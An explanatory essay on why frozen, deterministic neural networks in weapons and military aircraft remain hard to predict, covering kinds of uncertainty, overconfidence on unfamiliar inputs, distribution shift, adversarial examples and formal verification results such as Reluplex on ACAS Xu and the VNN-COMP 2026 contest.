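# Deterministic but unforeseeable behaviour of frozen neural networks in weapons

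## Two kinds of uncertainty, and what a frozen network is

Some weapons and military aircraft now use neural networks. One network may pick out a vehicle in a camera image, and another may turn readings of speed, height and an opponent's position into commands for the control surfaces. Each is a long arithmetic formula whose constants come from training rather than from an engineer's specification. A network is frozen if those constants stop changing before the system enters use. A frozen network is also deterministic, meaning it gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same.

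Writers on military AI nevertheless call such weapons unpredictable. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the "unpredictability of modern AI systems" can create new risks of conflict when a state deploys them in a tense region. If a network is a fixed calculation, in what sense can a weapon that uses it be unpredictable?

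A die and a sealed letter help with the answer. Before a throw, nobody can say which face of the die will end uppermost, and a thousand earlier throws leave the next one just as open. The letter has one text, which will be the same tomorrow. A person who has not opened it may have no idea of the contents, but opening it once ends the doubt. The doubt about the die is aleatory uncertainty: it comes from chance variation, and more knowledge of the system, as modelled, would not remove it. The doubt about the letter is epistemic uncertainty: it comes from what someone does not know, and more knowledge could reduce it. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on probability, derives the words from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. (Machine-learning authors mostly write "aleatoric", with the same meaning.)

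A frozen network by itself resembles the letter. The comparison may not hold for the whole weapon, because other parts, such as a noisy sensor, can introduce chance.

### What a frozen network computes

A neural network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by constants called weights, add up the products and one more constant, apply a simple function to the total, and pass the result on. Training finds the constants. Developers start with more or less arbitrary values, then repeatedly run the network on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error.

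Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe the whole procedure as function approximation, which produces a program that performs a task without anyone having written the instructions. Their description also covers reinforcement learning, in which the network improves by trial and error against a score rather than from labelled examples. The result is a policy, which they define as a function from the current state to the single action that maximises expected future reward.

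Freezing means that the developers stop adjusting the weights and release the network as it stands. Running it on an input to obtain an output is called inference, and inference changes no weight. (Training the network again would produce a different function.)

A very small example makes this concrete. Suppose a network has one unit, reads the length L of an object in metres, and computes

z = max(0, L − 4) − 1.

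The network reports "tank" if z is above 0. The expression max(0, L − 4) equals L − 4 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the most common simple function in modern networks. For a car 4 m long, z is max(0, 0) − 1 = −1, so the network does not report a tank. For a tank 7 m long, z is 3 − 1 = 2, so it reports "tank". These results are the same on every run. The formula also fixes an answer for lengths that nobody has tried, such as 12 m for a bus.

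With one unit, anybody can work out by hand that the dividing line is at L = 5, where z passes zero. An engineer can't read such a line off a working network. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024 by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains why this matters to people who must approve aircraft. In conventional engineering, it says, a designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and can trace each detail back to its reason. Learning breaks those links. The roadmap gives the example of a network with thousands of weights, each doing basic arithmetic, none of which an engineer can trace to a higher-level requirement. The network's makers can inspect every step of the calculation and still be unsure what the whole network will do.

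### Learned systems and learning systems

The FAA's roadmap divides AI in aircraft into *learned* AI, which is static in operation, and *learning* AI, which keeps changing as it operates. Developers train learned AI and put that version through safety assurance before releasing it. If they later retrain it on data from service, the update counts as a new version and goes through assurance again. No one can approve each version of learning AI in advance, so any assurance has to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA treats this as a matter for research. A frozen network is learned AI, which the roadmap describes as "fixed and deterministic algorithms". Pham (2024), the agency's chief scientist for AI, likewise writes in the slides *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* that "Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms".

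Five pages after calling learned AI deterministic, however, the roadmap calls for formal methods and testing tools "compatible with the stochastic nature of AI". A stochastic system, unlike a deterministic one, can give different outputs for the same input and internal state, because of a random draw or some uncontrolled variation. The phrase appears in a passage on learned AI, so it does not refer to systems that keep learning. It may refer to training, which usually involves random draws, or to the statistics of performance over many different inputs, but neither makes the released network stochastic. The two terms are easy to confuse, and here a technically careful regulator did so.

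The distinction between learned and learning systems also clarifies the term "post-deployment drift", which recurs in writing on military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it among the challenges of AI weapons and describe it as a decline in performance over time. A frozen network stays the same, but its performance can decline when its inputs change, for example because the enemy paints its vehicles or the seasons change. The FAA handles this case under ordinary in-service monitoring, as it would for a conventional system whose surroundings had changed.

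### Aircraft and munitions that carry learned models

The best-documented recent case is the Gripen E fighter, which Saab (2025) announced had completed three flights with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, the first on 28 May 2025. The pilot's aircraft gave control to Centaur, which flew beyond-visual-range combat manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire. By the third flight, on 3 June, the opponent was a real, crewed Gripen D, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*; the missiles were simulated. GovCon Exec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*, citing Helsing's website, reports that the agent was trained with reinforcement learning. It adds that, according to Saab, the trials also covered changing mission parameters and missing data.

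All of this information comes from the two companies. Breaking Defense also reported the flights, but relied on Saab's statement. Helsing has not published Centaur's weights or training data, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether the weights stayed fixed during the flights.

The United States flies a comparable testbed, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), an AI pilot can fly it with full autonomy, although the paper's own tests, in September 2024, kept a human pilot in the loop and concerned a separate safety layer. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a team prepared a neural network for live autonomous flight within six months. It was a liquid time-constant network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next, so it can respond differently to two identical sensor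 readings if the inputs before them differed. It is still deterministic, which is why the definition of "deterministic" has to mention internal state as well as input. According to the same paper, VISTA covers little of real combat because it has no real-world sensors, contested environment or uncooperative adversary.

The public knows less about munitions already used to kill in combat than about the aircraft that carry simulated missiles and a pilot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues name the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and crashes into it) that is widely used in Ukraine and "reportedly" includes autonomous targeting based on AI. Their survey of such weapons, which relies on public data from 2019 to 2024, does not establish what kind of model the Lancet carries or what its makers trained it on. It is reasonable to suppose, though unconfirmed, that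 all three systems run on frozen weights, since a developer who wants test results to apply in service has to field the version that passed the tests.

### Whose uncertainty, and about what

The machine-learning literature widely uses the words aleatoric and epistemic, but it applies them to a model's uncertainty about the world, whereas the weapons question concerns a person's uncertainty about the model's output. The literature largely follows the standard survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, gives the usual account: aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process that generates the data, such as wrong labels or overlapping classes, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about that process.

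The one-unit network shows the difference between uncertainty about the object and uncertainty about the output. Suppose a lorry and a tank are both 7 m long. Length alone cannot distinguish them, so given L = 7 it is uncertain which one is in the field. A machine-learning author who had only lengths to work with would call this uncertainty aleatoric. The output is certain, because the network computes z = 2 and outputs "tank" for both vehicles, and anyone who does the calculation knows this beforehand.

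The opposite case also occurs. A tank may stand in plain view, with no human observer in doubt about what it is, but nobody can predict how a large image network will classify it from an odd angle in melting snow.

Many networks also add to the confusion by outputting a probability instead of a verdict. If a frozen network gives "tank, 0.6" for an image, it gives 0.6 for that image every time. The number represents uncertainty about whether the image shows a tank, but the output is as fixed as the −1 for the car. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticises even specialists for repeatedly failing to distinguish clearly between a model's predictions and the process that generates the data. Discussions of weapons also involve the person who has to anticipate the model, which creates another opportunity for confusion.

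Current estimates of a model's uncertainty do not seem to be a reliable substitute for a person's, so a weapon might not be able to use them to flag unfamiliar inputs. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments in which methods meant to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately ranked inputs almost identically, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Another common method is to train several networks on the same data and use their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that under one kind of training this disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same, so several networks can give the same answer without that answer being reliable.

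Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, makes the person's position exact. For an output Y and an input X with the value x,

H(Y | X = x) = − Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x),

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If Y = f(X) for a fixed function f, then the output f(x) has probability 1 and every other output has probability 0. Since log₂ 1 = 0, and outcomes of probability 0 contribute nothing, the whole sum is zero:

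H(Y | X = x) = 0.

The input fully determines the output, so any uncertainty about Y must come from two other sources.

One kind is uncertainty about the input x. A commander who sends a weapon into an area does not know which objects it will meet. If 30 per cent of them are 7 m tanks and 70 per cent are 4 m cars, the entropy of the one-unit network's report before the encounter is − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7, or about 0.88 bits. The network adds no uncertainty of its own, so the entropy falls to zero once somebody measures the next object.

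The other is not having computed f(x). Here the formula needs a little help, because ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what he knows, including the result of every sum. A person with ten million weights on a disk is not in that position. One can represent his ignorance by treating the function itself as unknown and writing F for it. Then

H(Y | X = x) = H(Y | X = x, F) + I(Y; F | X = x).

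The first term on the right is the doubt he would still have if he knew the function, which is zero for a deterministic network. The second term, called mutual information, is the information he would gain about the output by learning the function. If he thinks two functions are equally likely and they give different outputs at x, he has one bit of doubt, the same as for a fair coin toss, and all of it is in the second term.

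A person may assign the same probability to a coin landing heads and to a network outputting 1 when neither has been tried. *It's all in your head* considers someone who knows only the chance that a program will output 1 and who regards repeat runs as interchangeable. That person's degree of belief that the next run will output 1 must equal that chance. If the program tosses a fair coin internally, the belief stays at one half however many times the program has run. If a frozen network receives the same input and starts from the same internal state on every run, the chance is either 0 or 1. Someone may reasonably begin with a belief of one half, but a single run shows whether the chance is 0 or 1.

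### Where the boundary lies

A standing objection is that a die roll was never a good example of chance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that anyone who knew a die's starting position and its every movement could calculate the face exactly. Whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on what one counts as knowledge. On this view, we are uncertain about the die for the same reason we are uncertain about a sealed letter: we lack information that exists, though for the die it is very hard to get.

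Engineers met this problem long before neural networks were common. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The label can therefore change without any change in the world. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* quotes their remark that aleatory uncertainty "transforms" into epistemic uncertainty once a way to learn more turns up. In the example of the lorry and the tank, the uncertainty looks irreducible when length is the only measurement, but adding height may remove much of it.

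Kirchhof and colleagues press the point further and show that respectable definitions contradict one another in very simple cases. Take someone who fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line will miss however much data arrives. One school calls the leftover error aleatoric, because nothing reduces it as long as the model is a straight line. Another refuses, because a curve would reduce it. Or take a learner who has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. By the measure of disagreement between the remaining candidates this is the greatest possible epistemic uncertainty, and by the number of candidates left it is close to the least. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise calls the boundary a modelling choice, and adds a category of its own, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables and categories are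 the right ones at all. (A network that knows only length and the word "tank" invites a good deal of that.)

These arguments refute the view that every uncertainty is inherently either aleatory or epistemic, but they do less damage to the claim about frozen networks. The dispute is over where to draw the line between the two kinds, and the line is sharp once a model has been stated. If the model consists of these weights, this input, this internal state and exact arithmetic, nothing in it is random. If it also includes the sensor, part of the uncertainty becomes aleatory; Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, treats the thermal noise in a measurement this way. Reliability engineers still use both terms, and Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat the two kinds as often present together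 and interacting. Because the answer depends on the model, anyone who calls a weapon random, or denies that it is, needs to say how much of the weapon they mean.

The network also differs from the die in practice, because anyone who has the network's file can calculate f(x) for any x they choose, while nobody at a gaming table has the measurements needed to calculate a throw.

The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the kind that more data will remove, is misleading in one respect that bears directly on weapons. Young shows that it matters where the data come from. His example has two places, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be either value. Labels at place 0 are coin flips independent of the bit, and labels at place 1 equal the bit. All the data come from place 0, and the task is to predict a label at place 1. None of the uncertainty about that label is aleatoric,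 because anybody who knew the bit would know the label. Yet a full bit of uncertainty remains however many observations are made at place 0, while a single observation at place 1 removes it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends partly on how the data are gathered. He separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data will reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere will reduce.

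The example is deliberately extreme because place 0 holds no information about the bit. An engineer can usually learn something about neighbouring cases from real test results. But the effect persists in a less extreme version that Young also analyses, where a small share of the data comes from place 1, with some noise in the labels there. If that share is one observation in 10,000, his bound implies that at least a quarter of the original doubt remains after 5,000 observations.

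Young writes about a learner predicting labels, but the same reasoning applies to a person predicting a network's outputs. Someone who knows the one-unit network only from its outputs can test it on 4 m cars and 7 m tanks any number of times and will get −1 and 2 every time. Countless functions give those two outputs but differ at other lengths, so repeating these tests cannot show which one the network computes. The uncertainty about an untried length is entirely epistemic. Removing it requires running the network at that length, or obtaining its formula and calculating the output, and either way someone must first think of that length.

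## What a fixed network does with inputs unlike its training data

Suppose a 12 m bus drives into view of the one-unit network. The developers trained and tested it on 4 m cars and 7 m tanks and never thought of buses. The formula only needs a length, so it yields an answer all the same:

z = max(0, 12 − 4) − 1 = 7.

Since 7 is above 0, the network reports "tank", and it will do so for every 12 m bus on every run.

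Many classifiers pass z through one more fixed step, the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The car gets a "tank" score of 0.27, the tank 0.88 and the bus 0.999. An operator who reads the score as confidence would trust the network most on the bus, the only one of the three it gets wrong.

The bus is a novel input because it differs from the training and test data in a way that affects the network's output. Novelty in this sense depends on the network as well as the object. A car in a colour absent from the training data is not novel to this network, because its only input is length.

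No example in the training data had any direct bearing on the answer for the bus, since a length that no example has contributes nothing to the error that training reduces. To see how much this leaves open, imagine that another developer uses the same cars and tanks and ends up with a network of two units:

z₂ = max(0, L − 4) − 2 max(0, L − 8) − 1.

The added unit stays at zero until the length passes 8 m, so the two networks give identical outputs for cars (−1) and tanks (2). For the bus, z₂ is 8 − 8 − 1 = −1, which gives a score of 0.27, and the second network does not report a tank. It is right about the bus only by chance, because nothing in its training data determined that result. Which of the two networks a developer gets may depend on incidental details such as the number of units and the initial weights.

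Training examples constrain a network's output more tightly for inputs close to them. Both networks give 1.9 for a tank that measures 6.9 m, and engineers rely on this continuity when they expect a system to handle vehicles that were not in its training data. What counts as "close" is obvious when the input is a single length but much less obvious when it is a picture, which matters in several of the experiments below.

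### A linear rule in every region

The function max(0, x) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it reduces to a linear rule, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that produce the same pattern form a region, and the same rule applies throughout that region.

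The one-unit network has two regions, with the rule z = −1 below 4 m and z = L − 5 above 4 m. The two-unit network has a third region, above 8 m, with the rule z₂ = 11 − L. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, although many never occur. When the input is many numbers instead of one, the regions are many-sided blocks with flat faces.

The outermost regions have no outer limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a consequence of this as a lemma. If all the numbers in any input are multiplied by a factor t, then as t grows, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, a single linear rule applies, so z = at + b for some constants a and b. Unless a is zero, z then grows without limit, either positively or negatively, and the logistic score approaches 1 or 0.

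For a railway carriage 25 m long, the one-unit network computes z = 20 and a score of 0.999999998, while the two-unit network computes z = −14 and a score of about 0.0000008. These scores indicate near certainty in opposite answers, although the two networks performed identically on everything their developers tried. The exception, where a is zero, also occurs in these networks. Below 4 m the rule is flat, so the score stays at a modest 0.27 however short the object is.

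A ReLU network's output usually changes steeply in the outer regions of its input space. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data, rather than becoming less certain as inputs become stranger.

The theorem needs some care with images, because a pixel value cannot exceed 255 and a photograph therefore cannot be scaled up indefinitely. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high in a bounded domain. However, a score of 0.999 may still be possible. To reduce overconfidence, Hein and colleagues added a training term that lowers confidence on inputs far from the data. They found that it worked surprisingly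 well on images without harming performance on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence* gives the classifier an extra class whose score provably exceeds those of the ordinary classes once the input is far enough from the training data.

It is doubtful that these remedies would help much in a weapon, because they are designed for inputs that are numerically far from the training data. A photograph of a bus uses the same range of pixel values as a photograph of a tank. If the lighting and background match, it may even be numerically closer to some tank photographs than those are to one another. A guarantee about inputs far from the training data would not cover such a photograph.

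### Shifted pictures, odd poses and foreign road signs

Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture, were for years the standard type for image recognition. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that small shifts or changes of scale could drastically alter such a network's prediction. Many engineers had assumed that the answer would stay the same if an object moved slightly within the frame. The paper traces the failure to two causes.

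A fixed network can respond differently to the same pattern when it shifts by one pixel, partly because of the network's architecture. Convolutional networks reduce their data from layer to layer, for instance by keeping every second value. According to the sampling theorem from signal processing, this loses no information only if the values vary slowly enough from place to place, and the usual architectures don't ensure this. If a row of pixels has the values 0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 9, keeping every second value, starting with the first, leaves 0, 0, 0. If the camera moves so that the pattern begins one pixel later, the same procedure leaves 9, 9, 9. The later layers then receive a dark patch in one case and a bright patch in the other.

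The other cause is the training. Developers commonly add shifted and resized copies of the training pictures so that the network learns to ignore such changes. Azulay and Weiss found that networks do learn this, but only for images very similar to typical training images. As with lengths, what a network learns about shifts holds near the training examples and may not hold elsewhere.

*Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), by Alcorn and colleagues, dealt with a larger change, in which familiar objects appear in unfamiliar orientations. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the experimenters used the network's own weights to find poses that it would misclassify. They could rotate an object in three dimensions by any amount, whereas most work on deliberately caused errors keeps the change small. The objects were still ordinary ones, so the textbook places the study on the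 border between research on attacks and research on unfamiliar data.

A search of this kind shows that some poses make the network fail, but not how often such poses will occur in use, because it deliberately looks for failures. The result is worrying for a targeting network mainly because unusual poses are common in war. Explosions overturn vehicles, and a drone may view an object from directly above when nearly all the training pictures show it from the side.

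*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of road-sign networks among the test problems of an annual contest. Eraşcu and Postovan, of the West University of Timişoara, trained the networks on photographs of German signs in 43 classes. They then tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs, without searching for ones that would cause errors. Before testing, they matched the labels and removed the kinds of sign that have no German counterpart. One network classified 96.45 per cent of the German signs correctly, 88.17 per cent of the Belgian and 81.50 per cent of the Chinese. A second scored 95.28, 87.78 and 83.90 per cent.

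The first network's error rate rose about fivefold, from 3.55 per cent on German signs to 18.5 per cent on Chinese signs. The network and the meanings of the signs were the same, and only the pictures differed. These networks are simplified, with most of their weights restricted to +1 and −1 so that they run on small hardware, and a larger network might lose less accuracy. The figures also can't be applied to thermal or overhead images of vehicles. But they illustrate that a test result measures how a network performs on pictures from a particular source.

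People can also construct inputs that cause errors. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, classifies these under cybersecurity, as intentional attacks, and brittleness under safety, as unintended failure. The division helps in deciding who should deal with a problem, but the network computes the same function whether an input arose by accident or was constructed as an attack.

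The road-sign networks show how close such inputs can be to ordinary ones. Eraşcu and Postovan took three test pictures for each of three networks and asked whether the network's answer would stay the same if every pixel value could change by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, which gave 45 questions. The winning program in the 2026 contest found a picture that changed the answer in 36 of them, and no program could prove that the answer would stay the same in any of the other nine.

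A defence ministry may acquire such weaknesses along with the network. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warned that developers often adapt a large public model to a new task by retraining only a small part of it. Weaknesses in the rest are likely to remain, and an opponent can study the public original for as long as it needs to.

### Why nobody can simply look up the answer

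Anyone who holds the weights can compute the network's output for a given picture, but a developer cannot run the network on every possible picture in advance and give the commander a table of the results.

The number of pictures rules this out. Many image networks take an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, and so

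256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,507

possible pictures. A computer that had tested a trillion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have got through fewer than 10^30. Nearly all of these pictures are meaningless speckle that no camera will ever record, so the number that matters is much smaller. It is still far too large for a list, and nobody has a rule that separates the pictures a camera could take from the rest. Even networks with few inputs are out of range. Five numbers stored with 32 bits each allow up to 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48.

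A list would be unnecessary if the function had a short description. "Reports a tank above 5 m" completely describes the one-unit network, and it covers the bus, the railway carriage and everything else. For a working image network, the only complete description is the weights. VGG16, a well-known network with inputs of the size just mentioned, has 138 million of them. The rule within any one region is simple, but a network with only 300 units can have up to 2^300 regions, or about 10^90. No one has a short description of such a network that would let them work out its answer to a new picture without running it.

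These two difficulties matter mainly because the commander cannot know, before the weapon leaves, which images its camera will record. If he knew, he could test the network on those images and ignore all others. Weather, smoke, damage and the habits of civilians all affect what the camera records, and the enemy has a strong incentive to present something the developers did not anticipate.

Feldman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that designers "cannot foresee all potential contexts", and described how the US Navy handles this problem with Aegis, a shipboard combat system that can engage targets semi-automatically or automatically. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of behaviour that the captain can activate. This narrows the range of situations in which the automatic functions will operate, although the board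 cannot predict individual encounters. Because the review takes place shortly before those situations occur, the board knows more about them than the designers did.

The length of the list and the lack of a short description make it hard to know the function f. Not knowing the battlefield is a separate problem, because it means not knowing the input x. A developer with unlimited computing power would still not know x, and even a commander with perfect reconnaissance would need access to the network to learn what f does with what he sees.

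### Proof over a whole range of inputs

A mathematical proof can get round the list because it can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose the developers of the one-unit network want to be sure that it never reports a tank for an object up to 4.5 m long. For any length between 0 and 4.5, L − 4 lies between −4 and 0.5. The unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.5, and z between −1 and −0.5. Since z is always below 0, the network doesn't report a tank for any length in the range.

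This is harder for networks with more units. The two-unit network reports no tank for any object between 12 and 14 m long, but a proof that treats the units as independent fails to show this. In that range the first unit lies between 8 and 10 and the second between 4 and 6, so the highest possible value of z₂ under that assumption is 10 − 2 × 4 − 1 = 1, which is above 0. The calculation combines the first unit's value at 14 m with the second unit's value at 12 m, although no object can have both lengths.

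Splitting the range solves this. The upper limit is 9 − 8 − 1 = 0 between 12 and 13 m, and 10 − 10 − 1 = −1 between 13 and 14 m. Neither is above 0, so the claim holds across the whole range. Programs that verify neural networks use the same method, but with tighter limits. They calculate the limits layer by layer and split the problem wherever these are too loose. They can split a range of inputs, as here, or treat the cases where a unit is on and off separately.

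In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of proof to networks with a practical purpose. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. The prototype's developers replaced the table with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle at which it lies, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. That network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system then gives the advice with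 the lowest score.

Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. As Katz and colleagues noted, simulations cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points, however many are run. They therefore specified ten properties and had their program search for an input that violated each one. A property was proved if the program could show that no such input existed.

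The program proved that, when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated limits, the networks never advise "clear of conflict". This held for all 42 networks the team tried. It also proved that when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network for that situation advises a strong right turn. Another property puts a ceiling on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The program proved this for 41 networks, after more than four days of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a different property, which concerned a single network.

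In one failed check, the search found an input for which a network's advice disagreed with the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow, was false for 35 networks. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, and on reflection this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the property. Experts had written down a requirement they did not actually want, even though the networks have only five inputs, all with plain physical meanings.

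Katz and colleagues also tested how stable the advice was around five arbitrarily chosen sets of input values. At three of them, changing each value by up to 0.1 (on the network's own scale) could not alter the advice. At the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter it, but a change of 0.025 could not. The margin of safety therefore varies within a single network, and a developer has to establish it separately for each set of inputs of interest. The program used ordinary computer arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate any of these proofs.

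### The cost of a general method

Checking 300 units took days because they can have up to 2^300 patterns of on and off. A crude method would consider every pattern. Reluplex avoided nearly all of them, because after it had split on about a tenth of the units, the calculated limits often determined whether the others were on or off. This isn't guaranteed to happen, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete.

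It is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits leads a given ReLU network to an output within given limits. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. But nobody knows a method that always quickly finds such an input or shows that there is none, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof translates a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT starts with a number of switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switch settings and requires at least one of them. The question is whether some way of setting the switches meets all the conditions together. Write 1 for a setting that is present and 0 for one that is absent. A single ReLU can then test a condition with the settings q₁, q₂ and q₃:

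y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three are 0, y is 1 − 1 = 0. If one or more are 1, the maximum is 0 and y is 1. Now let the network add up the results for all n conditions. The total is n exactly when every condition holds. Anyone with a fast general method for deciding whether a network can output n would therefore have a fast method for 3-SAT, and with it for thousands of other problems that have resisted one for decades. (The full proof also deals with inputs that lie between 0 and 1.)

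This result shows that even when every weight in a ReLU network is fixed and open to inspection, determining whether the network ever does a certain thing can be intractable. However, the result concerns the worst case. It does not imply that any particular network in a weapon is hard to analyse, and methods for analysing ReLU networks have improved considerably since 2017.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

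In the 2026 contest, three programs settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The organisers asked about the first four properties for all 45 networks and about the other six for one network each. Much of the improvement came from better algorithms, but these programs also ran on graphics processors, which Katz and colleagues did not use. The table gives the best single program's results on this and several other sets of problems, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

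| Networks | Numbers in one input | Questions | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable, hard cases | 3,072 or more | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Road signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
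| Indoor objects, moving camera | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The VGG16 result is the most striking because the network has 138 million weights and takes the same 150,528 input numbers that make it infeasible to list every possible picture. Size alone no longer rules out proving how a network will behave. The YOLO result is closest to the work of a targeting system, because YOLO networks find objects in a scene and draw boxes around them. The contest version is much smaller than one in service would be. It takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, and its proposers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one to make verification easier.

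The programs proved only modest claims about these pictures. In most of the image problems, they had to determine whether any change to one photograph, within certain limits, could alter the network's answer. For VGG16, the number of pixels that could change ranged from one to all of them. In one of the sets of small colour photographs, each value could change by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice. Each proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but all of them look like the original photograph.

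Such a limit excludes even a shift of one pixel. If a dark hull with a value of 40 stands against snow with a value of 220, moving the picture by one pixel changes some values by 180, which is ninety times the permitted amount. The proof therefore doesn't cover the small shifts that Azulay and Weiss studied, or the next frame from a moving drone.

One set of problems tests whether networks that recognise indoor objects keep the same answer when the camera moves or rotates slightly. The best programs proved that they do in 93 of 100 cases, but the displacements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and the rotations a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The six violations might not occur with a real camera. The problems set a lowest and a highest value for each pixel during the movement and let the pixels vary independently, so the picture that changes the answer may be one that no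 camera position produces.

Developers can train a network to make its behaviour easier to prove, but this reduces its accuracy. Kaulen supplied six such classifiers to the contest. One of them, trained on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 83.54 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For 66.04 per cent, the verifier could also prove that changing each value by up to 2 steps would not make the answer wrong. For a further 6.58 per cent, it reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds. Training the same type of network to withstand changes of 8 steps lowered ordinary accuracy to 57.19 per cent and provable accuracy to 35.49 per cent. A military customer would have to decide whether the stronger guarantee justifies using a network that misclassifies more than 40 per cent of the test pictures.

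The verifiers are themselves software and sometimes give wrong answers. The organisers recorded 955 answers from one early-stage program as incorrect or lacking the required evidence, along with 94 from another, 58 from a third and one from the overall winner. A false report of a violation is easier to catch than a false report that none exists, because a program that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for the contest.

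### Stating "is a tank" in pixels

Every question in the contest consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, both written as formulas. These are easy to write for ACAS Xu, because "the intruder is directly ahead" translates into limits on a distance and two angles, and the old table provides a standard for the right advice. The same is often true of networks that control a vehicle. One set of problems in the contest concerns the stability of a controller for a simple model of a four-rotor drone, described by six numbers. Two programs settled all 80 questions about it, with 68 proofs and 12 violations. The makers of a fighter's manoeuvring network that takes speed, height and an opponent's position could at least write down requirements of this kind.

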